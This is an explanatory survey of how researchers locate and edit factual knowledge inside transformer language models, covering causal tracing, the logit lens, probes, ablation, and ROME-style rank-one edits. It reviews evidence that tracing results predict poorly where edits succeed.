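# Unsupervised Heuristics for Locating Where Knowledge Is Stored in a Neural Network

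## What it means for a fact to be stored somewhere in a network

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Training adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behavior, until the predictions are good, and the model learns facts in the process. For example, it will often continue "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris". Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, as in (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). Since the weights are all that remains of training, the fact must be in them somehow. *Localization* means any procedure that assigns a fact, or a larger body of knowledge, to particular layers, neurons or weights.

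Many localization methods start with a question whose answer the researcher already knows, and look for the parts of the network that the answer depends on. *Unsupervised heuristics* don't need a known answer. They calculate a statistic that takes little compute, such as an entropy, an energy, a variance or a list of singular values, from the weights or from the activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a text), and pick the place where the statistic stands out. Whether the network stores a fact there depends first on what "stores" means, and people use the word in several different ways.

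### How a transformer recalls a fact

Most current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the standard description. The model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes two updates and adds them on:

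x_new = x_old + (attention output) + (MLP output)

This running vector at each token position is called the *residual stream*. Because layers only add to it, whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them writes something that cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

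Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions: each attention head lets a token draw on the vectors of the tokens before it. The MLP, or feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the incoming vector, K and V are weight matrices with one row for each neuron, and f is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the sum of f(x·kᵢ)vᵢ over all neurons i. The row kᵢ acts as a key, and the better it matches x, the more strongly neuron i fires. The row vᵢ is the neuron's output vector, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires.

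Geva, Schuster and colleagues argued in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that these layers function as memories as well as resembling them formally. They took a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, sampled 160 keys, and collected the training passages that activated each key most. Human annotators found at least one recognizable pattern for every key; one key in the top layer responded to text about television shows. The researchers also read each output vector as a prediction of the next token. In the lower ten layers, its top prediction almost never matched the token that followed the passage that most activated the key. In the upper six, it matched in at most 3.5% of cases, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but far below what one would expect from a dictionary with one fact per entry. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons,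 and in at least about 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it.

The key-value formula describes exactly what an MLP layer computes, but it does not imply that one neuron holds one fact. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) constructs MLPs that store a chosen set of facts and work inside a transformer. Replacing one of these MLPs with another replaces the facts. This proves that an MLP can serve as a fact table, but does not show how far ordinary training produces one.

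Recall involves attention as well as the MLP layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced about 1,200 prompts through each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. In their example, the model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". At the last token of the subject, "Music", the early MLP layers add a wide range of information associated with the company. In GPT-2, cancelling the MLP updates in ten consecutive early layers reduced the share of subject-related words decodable from that position by about 88%, while cancelling attention instead reduced it by less than 30%. Meanwhile, information about the relation, "is owned by", travels to the final token. In the upper layers, attention heads at the final token then extract the answer from the subject's vector. They have to select it from many candidates,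 because before this step the right answer ranked on average about 1,000th among the words decodable from the subject.

Some of the attention heads that extracted the answer stored the pairing of subject and answer in their own weights, where a search confined to MLP layers would miss it. This was the case for 30% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. In GPT-2, the pairings were spread over 150 heads.

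### Four questions in one

Asking where a network stores a fact can mean asking where an observer can decode the fact, where the model uses it in its computation, which weights training changed to hold it, or which weights an editor should change to replace it.

Decoding is the easiest to test. The "logit lens" applies the model's own unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through. In *LensLapse*, Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) applied it to the six-layer model Pythia-70M with the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". The top token was "business" at layer 3, "capital" at layer 4, and "Tokyo" only at layers 5 and 6. A different method can give a different depth. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) used prompts about chemical elements to train linear probes, which are simple regressions from activations to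 a known quantity. The probes recovered atomic numbers well from the middle layers of Llama models, but the logit lens did not rank a token such as "12" among the likely ones until much later.

The same probes could recover an element's group (its column in the periodic table) from middle-layer activations about as well when the prompt asked about atomic number as when it asked about the group. The activations therefore contained the information even when the prompt did not require it. In general, an accurate probe shows that activations correlate with a fact, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, but gives no evidence that the model relies on it. A flexible enough probe may even have learned the task on its own.

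A researcher has to interfere with the computation to find out what it uses. Causal tracing does this by corrupting the subject, then restoring one internal state at a time to see how far the probability of the right answer recovers. Another method is to block attention. In the 2023 recall study, preventing the final token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

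Neither kind of evidence establishes which weights came to hold the fact through training. Replacing an activation also overwrites everything that earlier layers put into it, so a researcher cannot tell a layer that retrieves a fact from one that passes it along. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) therefore swapped weights instead of activations. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts about films and actors, then copied parts of the fine-tuned weights into the original model at chosen token positions. Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and the final token restored nearly all of the new knowledge, while using them at every other position restored almost none. The method needs a version of the model that lacks the fact, which exists for facts added in fine-tuning but hardly ever for facts learned in the original training run.

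The editing question is practical, and its answer can be a place that didn't hold the fact before, though position still matters. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a model with built-in lookups where facts about a user can be written. Writing the same 16 facts into an early lookup, with the same effort, reduced recall from perfect to about a quarter. The paper attributes this drop to later layers reworking the early change.

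An invented example shows how the four answers can differ. In a 28-layer model, training put the Eiffel Tower fact into a single neuron of layer 5. When the subject appears, the neuron adds a vector that favors "Paris" over "Rome" by 4 points in the final scores. An attention head in layer 15 carries this information to the final token. Someone then edits the MLP of layer 20 so that it adds 10 points in favor of "Rome" at the final token when the prompt contains this subject. The lead of "Paris" over "Rome" becomes 4 − 10 = −6, so the model answers "Rome".

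In the unedited model, the fact can be decoded from layer 6 onward. The computation uses the neuron in layer 5 and the head in layer 15, and training changed the weights of layer 5. Yet an edit at layer 20 succeeds. Whether it is better than an edit at layer 5 depends on what else each edit disturbs. After the layer 20 edit, the old fact can still be decoded from layers 6 through 19, which is a serious problem if the goal was to remove it.

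In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) suggested that overriding of this kind explains why edits can work in layers where causal tracing finds little. They wrote, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They offered this as a hypothesis and noted the difficulty that later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so it ought to matter where information enters the stream.

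### What a method needs to be given

Localization methods also differ in the information they require, and this limits how specific their answers can be.

Some heuristics need only the weights, with no data. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) uses random matrix theory, which predicts the singular values of a matrix filled with random numbers. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches each of its independent input directions. Departures from the prediction suggest where training has left structure. Because the calculation doesn't involve any particular fact, it can at best indicate a region that has learned something.

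Other methods run ordinary text through the model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, averaged the size of each MLP neuron's activation over 2,000 training passages and measured how evenly the activity was spread across neurons. This describes how many of a layer's neurons are in general use, but again gives no information about any particular fact.

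Prompts that name a subject but leave out the answer allow a narrower search. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay et al., 2026) used phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and ranked neurons by how strongly and consistently they fired. Because the relation changes from prompt to prompt, the ranking favors neurons tied to the person over those tied to a single fact about him.

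The most specific methods use prompts and their correct answers. Causal tracing measures the probability of the correct answer. Gradient attribution calculates how the answer's score would respond to a small change in each component. An unsupervised heuristic is any rule that works without the answer, whether it uses weights, unlabelled text or prompts about a subject.

The case for such a rule is partly that it saves computation. Restoring each internal state separately takes 280 runs for a ten-token prompt in a 28-layer model, and those runs cover only one fact. Someone who wants to make thousands of edits would prefer a faster method. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) selects the layer whose MLP activations are largest in response to the input, and edits that layer and its two neighbors. Saving computation is a weaker argument than it used to be,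 however, because Ferrando and colleagues describe a gradient approximation that scores every connection in a network with two forward passes and one backward pass.

The lack of answers is harder to work around. Unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove specified knowledge, may start with documents but no list of questions. An auditor looking for knowledge that a model should not have may not know what to ask. In these cases, a statistic that needs no answer would be valuable even if it were slow to compute.

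### Correlation, ablation and redundancy

A statistic computed by observing a network can only show a correlation. A neuron that fires at every mention of Barack Obama might be essential to recalling facts about Obama, or it might be a by-product that no later component uses. The usual test is *ablation*, which means switching the component off or replacing its output, then checking what the model can no longer do.

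Yona and colleagues' ranking linked a neuron in layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B to Obama. When they multiplied its activation by −3, a normalized score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. This is much better evidence than the ranking alone that the neuron affects recall of facts about Obama, since changing a merely correlated neuron would not produce so selective a loss. But multiplying by −3 is a harsher test than switching the neuron off, because it reverses and triples the neuron's contribution to the residual stream. The loss also does not prove that the neuron stored the facts. If layer 2 recognizes the subject and later layers supply the facts, disrupting the recognition would make all of the facts unavailable.

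Ablation can also make a component look dispensable when it matters a good deal in the intact model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer from a 7-billion-parameter model during factual recall and found that a later attention layer contributed more, partly compensating for the removal. In all but the late layers, the effect of ablating a layer correlated poorly with that layer's direct contribution to the answer.

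*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains much of this without supposing that anything switches on in response to damage. The researchers studied four models as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. The researchers multiplied the signal in these neurons by a factor λ, where 1 is the intact model, 0 removes the signal and −1 reverses it, and measured the contribution E of later components. E followed a straight line, E = own + γλ, for 68 of 81 candidates. For 52 of them the slope γ was negative, so these components were already working against the core neurons in the undamaged model. Removing the core signal raises such a component's contribution by |γ|. This rise looks like repair, but it happens because the signal that drove the opposition is gone. Under either explanation, the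 loss measured after ablation understates what the ablated neuron was doing.

A network may also store the same fact twice. In some cases that Nief and colleagues examined, the fine-tuned weights at the actor's name were enough on their own to produce the new fact, and so were those at the final token. When both routes work, disabling one leaves the answer intact, so a researcher who tests them one at a time could conclude that neither matters. Spreading a fact across layers causes a similar problem. The 88% drop in the 2023 recall study came from cancelling ten MLP layers together, which does not show that any one of them was necessary.

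Many facts, then, may not be stored in any single place. A heuristic that picks the layer or neuron with the highest score will still return one, because every list of scores has a maximum. That result is evidence of where a fact is stored only if intervening there affects the network's recall of the fact more than intervening at other places of the same size.

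## Causal tracing: locating facts by intervention

Causal tracing is the easiest causal measurement to check an unsupervised heuristic against. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it alongside the editing method ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), and researchers often use it to choose which layers later editing methods modify.

### Three runs

The method starts from a prompt that the model completes correctly.

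1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher saves all the internal states and records the probability of the right answer, p_clean.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. The noise usually has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The other words stay intact. The probability of the right answer falls to p_noised.
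3. In the restoration run, the subject is still noisy, but at one token position and one layer the researcher overwrites the state with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers compute from this mixture, and the probability becomes p_restored.

Repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a grid of effects. Meng and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with ten samples of noise, since a single sample can be unrepresentative. There are two common ways to express the effect:

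raw effect = p_restored − p_noised

fractional effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

Hase and colleagues give the example "The Space Needle is in the city of". GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and adding noise to the subject lowers this to 0.001. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.600 (an invented figure), the raw effect would be 0.599. The fractional effect, which is the share of the lost probability that is recovered, would be 0.599 / 0.922, or about 0.65.

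The fraction puts facts on a common scale even if the model assigns some much higher probabilities than others. It becomes unreliable when the noise barely lowers the probability. A second invented fact has a probability of 0.05 when clean, 0.03 with noise and 0.06 after restoration. Its raw effect is only 0.03, but its fractional effect is 1.5, which raises the average fraction over the two facts to about 1.08. Researchers handle this in different ways. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which traces how language models evaluate sources, interprets values above 1 as amplification beyond the clean prediction and caps its results at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, dropped every fact whose probability fell by 0.01 or less.

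A researcher can restore the whole residual stream at a position or only the output of one MLP or attention layer. A single layer's output contributes little to the residual stream, and Meng and colleagues found that restoring it alone generally had a negligible effect, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers together and plotted the result at the middle of the window.

### The early site in GPT models

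Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt brought the answer back, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from those states. Restoring the residual stream much earlier, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject, also recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half the loss. In the Space Needle prompt, this token is "le", the end of "Needle", which comes before "is in the city of", so the model computes this state without using those words.

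MLP layers contributed most at this early site. Restoring a window of MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

A further experiment tested whether the MLP layers help recall the fact or only pass information along. The researchers restored a clean state at the subject's last token but froze the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern. A clean early state seems to help because the MLP layers above it process it further, and this processing is complete by the higher layers. However, the frozen MLP layers also kept adding outputs computed from the corrupted subject to the residual stream, which could explain part of the lost effect.

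The early site also appeared in two smaller versions of GPT-2, in GPT-J and in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although the peak layers differed. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of these layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Traces of newer models

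Kwon and colleagues traced 100 facts in three newer models, each in a base version and a version further trained to follow instructions. They restored single residual-stream states and averaged the fractional effects at the subject's last token. They then chose to edit the six consecutive layers with the largest total effect.

| Model | Peak layer, base (effect) | Peak layer, instruction-tuned (effect) | Six layers selected, base | Six layers selected, instruction-tuned |
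|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 (0.28) | 4 (0.34) | 2–7 | 3–8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 (0.34) | 12 (0.31) | 8–13 | 9–14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 (0.83) | 14 (1.11) | 6–11 | 12–17 |

For Qwen3-8B, the layers selected for the base and instruction-tuned versions do not overlap, but the rest of the profile does not support the conclusion that tuning moved the facts. Layer 8 scored 0.83 before tuning and 0.81 after it, while layer 14 rose from 0.70 to 1.11. Both regions mattered in both versions, which the location of the maximum alone does not show. The samples were also small and not identical, with 48 usable facts for the base version and 41 for the tuned one. An average above 1 suggests that some facts with small denominators may be inflating the result, as in the invented example above.

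Masked diffusion language models are a harder test of the early site. They generate text by filling in hidden tokens, using words on both sides, so there is less reason to expect information about a subject to gather at its last token. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, still found the early site at that token, in the early-to-middle MLP layers, for the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream. The effect was weaker than in comparable conventional models. Among facts of similar clean probability, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA-3's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen2.5's. Park and Jo take this to mean that recall in the diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions.

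They also compared tracing with two other methods. Gradient attribution multiplied each MLP output by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Knockout set ten layers of MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero and measured the damage. Tracing's ranking of layers correlated with attribution's at 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream, and with knockout's at 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. The agreement with knockout is valuable because tracing tests whether a state is enough to bring the answer back, while knockout tests whether the answer survives without it.

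These correlations are better evidence for a region of layers than for an exact layer. Park and Jo compared all the scores over windows of ten layers, and neighboring windows share nine of them, which smooths each curve. Any two smooth curves that are high in early layers and low in late ones will correlate strongly. On individual prompts in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues had found that integrated gradients, a related method, gave scattered maps that highlighted neither the last subject token nor the middle MLP layers. Averaging over many facts and smoothing over layers may explain much of the difference, but the two gradient methods also differ.

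The kind of knowledge also affects where the trace peaks. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each as a formula, a description in words and a numerical instance. An instance of the geometric mean rule would be that the geometric mean of 4 and 9 is 6. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions peaked in layers 2–4 and instances in layers 13–15. Three other models showed the same order, with the narrowest gap in LLaMA-3-8B (layers 7–9 and 15–16). The 1,000 samples per form came from repeating prompts for the same 200 rules, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent samples would be.

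Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the model stores each form. But an instance requires a calculation as well as a rule, and the model may instead retrieve one stored rule early and apply it several layers later. Tracing would also give different peaks for the formula and the instance in that case.

Mixture-of-experts models allow a finer search because they divide each MLP layer into many parallel networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) selects a layer and an expert on one set of facts, then tests them on another. Most layer-level traces lack this safeguard against choosing a location whose effect was largest only by chance. The selected expert had a positive effect in Qwen3, but the result in Mixtral was borderline. This difference remained under looser criteria for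 including facts, which brought in almost entirely new test cases.

### What can move the peak

The noise has to be strong enough to make the right answer much less likely. When Meng and colleagues reduced it from three standard deviations to one, the right answer lost so little probability that they could hardly distinguish the effects of individual states. Noise drawn from other distributions worked, but with smaller effects. However, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that strong noise gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data. Some of the apparent recovery could then be recovery from a malfunction that has little to do with the fact. Replacing the subject with another real name is a milder kind of corruption.

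The choice of tokens also matters. Corrupting the subject shows the route that information about the subject takes, but much less about how the model processes the relation, because the words expressing the relation remain intact. Adding noise to the token after the subject did not substantially change Meng and colleagues' results. However, the last subject token was not always the important one. The decisive token was "Windows" for the maker of "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric". Tracing only the last subject token will miss such cases.

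Restoring a window of layers can exaggerate how strongly an effect is localized. If a researcher restores the MLP output of layer 5 alone, the MLPs of layers 6 to 10 still respond to a noisy subject and add misleading information. Restoring layers 5 to 10 together prevents this, so the window's effect can exceed the sum of its layers' individual effects. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* therefore recommends trying single layers first.

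Using a window also shifts the peak. Hase and colleagues point out that with a window of ten, the score plotted at layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1–5, because there are no layers below layer 1. The score at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1–10, which gives it an advantage over layers 1–4 that is unrelated to where the model stores knowledge. When they narrowed the window, many peaks moved toward the first and last layers. A forum post on ROME, *But is it really in Rome?*, makes the more basic objection that a ten-layer window cannot identify a single layer.

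The location with the strongest effect varies considerably between facts, which averaging obscures. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the best MLP window for each fact raised the probability of the answer to 23.6% on average, close to the 27.0% of the clean run. The best single location for all facts together raised it only to 15.0%. Some of this gap arises because picking the maximum separately for each fact selects for chance highs. However, Hase and colleagues also found wide variation in GPT-J, where their 652 facts had peaks in many layers, including 1–3 and 16–20. Only 74 had concentrated effects, meaning that at most three layers besides the peak reached half its height. For the rest, the effect rose over a broader range of layers, and a small disturbance could move the peak.

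Rephrasing is one such disturbance. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a graphical tool for examining and editing knowledge in transformers, and uses it to trace several wordings of the same fact in GPT-2 XL. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" traced to layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12, and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" to layer 20. For the Space Needle, one wording traced to layer 18 and two others to layer 14.

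The logit lens showed "Seattle" among the ten most likely tokens as early as layer 2 or 3 in two of the three Space Needle prompts. Both prompts ended in "downtown", and the early signal disappeared when the researchers moved that word ahead of the subject. They suspect a simple association between "downtown" and "Seattle". A prompt can evidently provide a second path to the answer, in which case the trace reflects the prompt's wording as well as the stored fact.

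These are a handful of cases, and Benz and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need deeper investigation. Some of the spread may come from the random noise, and the wordings are not perfectly equivalent, since a tower can be "in the middle of" a park. But the weights were the same for all three Eiffel Tower prompts, so if the fact has a fixed location in them, a difference of eight layers must come from how the model uses the fact or from error in the method. The results did tend to fall in the same broad region of the model, consistent with the averages in the earlier studies.

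### Carrying a fact and storing it

Much of this criticism assumes that tracing should identify the weights that hold a fact. Hase and colleagues found that tracing is almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit, but they still defend it as a way to find which representations carry the information as the model processes a prompt. Under this reading, the three Eiffel Tower results need not contradict one another, because different words before the subject can change when the model assembles the information, even if the source is the same.

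The defence is sound, but it limits what a trace can establish. A residual-stream state may score high only because it carries information that an earlier layer supplied. A high score for a window of MLP outputs is more specific because it measures the effect of what those layers add, but they may add it in response to something that earlier layers retrieved.

A low score is also ambiguous. If the answer depends on two states together, restoring either one alone may have little effect, so both may score low even though both are necessary.

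Tracing can therefore serve as a causal reference for judging an unsupervised heuristic, with a known and fairly large error. That error should first be measured on the model in question by repeating the trace with different noise, window sizes and wordings. If rephrasing the prompt moves the peak between layers 12 and 20, a heuristic that selects layer 14 agrees with tracing about as well as traces of different wordings agree with each other. Given the results for Qwen3-8B, the reference should also come from the same version of the model.

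A statistic's agreement with causal tracing on the average layer is weak evidence that it locates facts. Traces of many models peak in the early or middle layers, so a statistic that peaks there for any text, even text without facts, would match the average trace without locating anything. A more demanding test is whether the statistic peaks later for facts whose traces peak later, and whether it predicts each fact's peak layer better than a rule that always picks the same layer. A statistic that passed would predict, with little compute, where the model carries a fact during recall, but it would not show whether the weights there also store the fact.

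## Whether localization predicts where edits succeed

If the weights of one layer hold a fact, that layer seems the natural place to change it. Meng and colleagues relied on this idea when they used average traces to choose the layer that their editing method, ROME, modifies. Other editing methods choose their layer with an unsupervised heuristic, and the success of their edits could be mistaken for proof that the heuristic located the facts.

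### How a rank-one edit works

ROME changes one matrix, W, in one MLP layer. W turns the activations of the layer's neurons into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a memory in which Wk = v, where k is a key and v is a value. These terms are broader here than in the neuron-by-neuron description. The key consists of all the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and the value is the layer's whole output at that token. According to Park and Jo, the key encodes the subject, and the value encodes the relation and object.

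Moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome takes three steps.

1. Run the model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and record k.
2. Find a new value v*. The researcher adds a vector to v and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model gives "Rome" a high probability. Varied text before the prompt makes the new value work in more than one context, and a penalty discourages changes to other predictions.
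3. Change W so that k now produces v*, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The third step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C, estimated from a sample of text, summarizes the keys the layer usually receives. The edit has rank one because everything it adds to the output points in a single direction, v* − Wk. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v*. For the key k′ of another subject, the output moves in the same direction, scaled by kᵀC⁻¹k′ / kᵀC⁻¹k. If this ratio is 0.02 for the Louvre, the Louvre's value shifts by 2% of the change made for the Eiffel Tower. C⁻¹ keeps the ratio small for most subjects by giving less weight to directions that many keys share. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

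The formula contains no information about where the model stored the old fact. The researcher picks a layer, and the optimization finds whatever value at that layer produces the new answer. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the default is layer 6, based on the average traces.

Hase and colleagues measured edit success with a rewrite score, where p is the probability of the new answer:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

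An edit that raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95. A paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. A neighborhood score measures the edit's effect on a similar subject that shares the old answer, such as Marseille after an edit to the country of Paris. It equals 1 if the probability of the new answer has not changed for that subject.

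### The test on 652 facts

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a false replacement, and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers, restoring five layers at a time and recording the largest effect at any token. They then used ROME to insert the false answer at layer 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 or 28.

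The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. If edits worked best where a fact is stored, the facts with the strongest tracing effects at layer 6 should have been the easiest to edit there, and the correlation would have been positive.

The researchers also fitted regressions to the scores from all layers together. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.947), while the tracing effect alone accounted for 1.6%. A regression that used both, and let the effect of tracing differ between layers, accounted for 94.8%. Once the edited layer is known, the tracing effect therefore adds almost nothing to a prediction of the scores.

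This finding held under several changes to the experiment, including a second dataset (ZSRE), a second model (GPT-2 XL), a wider tracing window, and a localization method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts with concentrated traces, where adding the trace raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929. This suggests that the finding isn't just a result of most facts being spread across many layers.

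### How much depends on the last layer

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28. Nearly all of the R² of 0.947 must therefore come from layer 28, so the high value doesn't mean that the exact choice of layer is very important.

A short calculation confirms this. Hase and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 0.315 for predictions based on tracing alone. With the R² of 0.016, this implies that the rewrite scores had a variance of about 0.101. Layer averages between 0.96 and 1 can contribute at most 0.02², or 0.0004, which is 0.4% of that variance. At least 0.943 of the 0.947 must then come from the contrast between layer 28 and the other layers, and a contrast that large requires an average score near zero at layer 28.

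ROME changes a layer's output at the last token of the subject, but the model makes its prediction at the last token of the prompt. After layer 28, the last layer, no attention layer remains to carry the change from one token to the other, so an edit there would fail regardless of where the model stored the fact. The regression therefore supports only the claim that ROME fails in the last layer and works almost everywhere else, which is much narrower than its R² suggests.

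The high scores also weaken the evidence against tracing, because when nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for a trace to predict. Paraphrase scores vary more, so they are a better test. For these scores, layer alone gave an R² of 0.279, and adding tracing raised it to 0.303. This gain is small, and it may not mean that stronger tracing effects predict better edits. On an overall score that averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighborhood scores, stronger tracing effects were associated with somewhat worse edits at most layers.

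Other editing methods gave similar results. With ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, the choice of layer explained less of the variation than it did with ROME, but adding tracing still raised R² by only 0.002, from 0.756. The ceiling and the last layer explain why the choice of layer looked so important, but even allowing for them, tracing is not a useful guide to where to edit.

### Five editing problems

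Causal tracing adds noise to the subject and tests whether the right answer returns, while a normal edit leaves the subject intact and promotes a wrong answer. Hase and colleagues therefore tested four other editing problems, some of them closer to tracing. They tried each problem with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of one layer and fine-tuning of five adjacent layers.

| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | R² from layer alone, across methods | Largest gain from adding tracing |
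|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make a false answer more likely | 0.677–0.947 | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Bring back the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 0.067–0.751 | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Make the right answer less likely | 0.643–0.925 | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make the right answer more likely | 0.383–0.905 | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | Make the right answer more likely when the subject is noisy | 0.345–0.697 | 0.032 |

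The result for Fact Erasure is perhaps the most surprising, since removing a fact would seem to require finding it, but the experiment tested suppression more than removal. Its score measured only how far the right answer's probability fell, and a model can stop giving an answer while the weights that supplied it remain intact.

Fact Forcing was the one partial success. When the researchers fine-tuned five layers, adding tracing results to layer choice as a predictor raised R² from 0.634 to 0.666, explaining about 9% of the variation that layer choice had left unexplained. With ROME, the gain was only 0.003. Tracing helped less with Fact Amplification, which has the same target answer but an intact subject, so the noisy input seems to connect tracing and editing. Editing a model to answer questions about a garbled subject has little practical use, and even for this task, always choosing an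 early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

### Why an edit can succeed away from the fact

These results fit well with the hypothesis that edits override a fact. An edit can do this from a layer before the ones that supply the fact, by changing their input, or from a layer after them. ROME is well suited to both because it optimizes the new value with the rest of the network in place. If other parts of the network still supply the old answer, gradient descent finds a value strong enough to outweigh it.

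If an edit overrides the old fact, traces of that fact should remain in the network. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) found such traces in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They edited models, then added a short prefix related to the old answer before the question. In one example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as president again answered Joe Biden after the prefix "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, every ROME edit in their test set succeeded on the original prompt, but the old answer returned in 38% to 62% of cases with a prefix, depending on its type.

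These rates do not apply to edits in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases prone to such reversals. The model may also have copied the old answer from the prefix instead of recalling it. However, Xie and colleagues traced the reversals partly to particular attention heads in later layers, and found information about the old answer in those heads' output weights, which ROME does not edit. This fits the earlier finding that some attention heads themselves store pairings of subject and answer.

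Hase and colleagues conclude more generally that tracing and editing answer different questions. A successful edit at a chosen layer therefore does not confirm a localization, because the same edit might have worked just as well at other layers. Researchers have nonetheless often used successful edits as confirmation.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines truthfulness, a general behavior, in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had used linear probes to select the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, then added a vector to each selected head's output to make the model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, editing the selected heads worked far better than editing random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By the usual standard, this would be good evidence that truthfulness was localized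 in those heads.

But the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the vectors. Where the probe was inaccurate, the vector was probably poor too, which would have biased the comparison against the random heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. With these edits, random heads were often as effective as the selected ones, and both did nearly as well as training the output weights of all the heads. When Wang and Veitch edited 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

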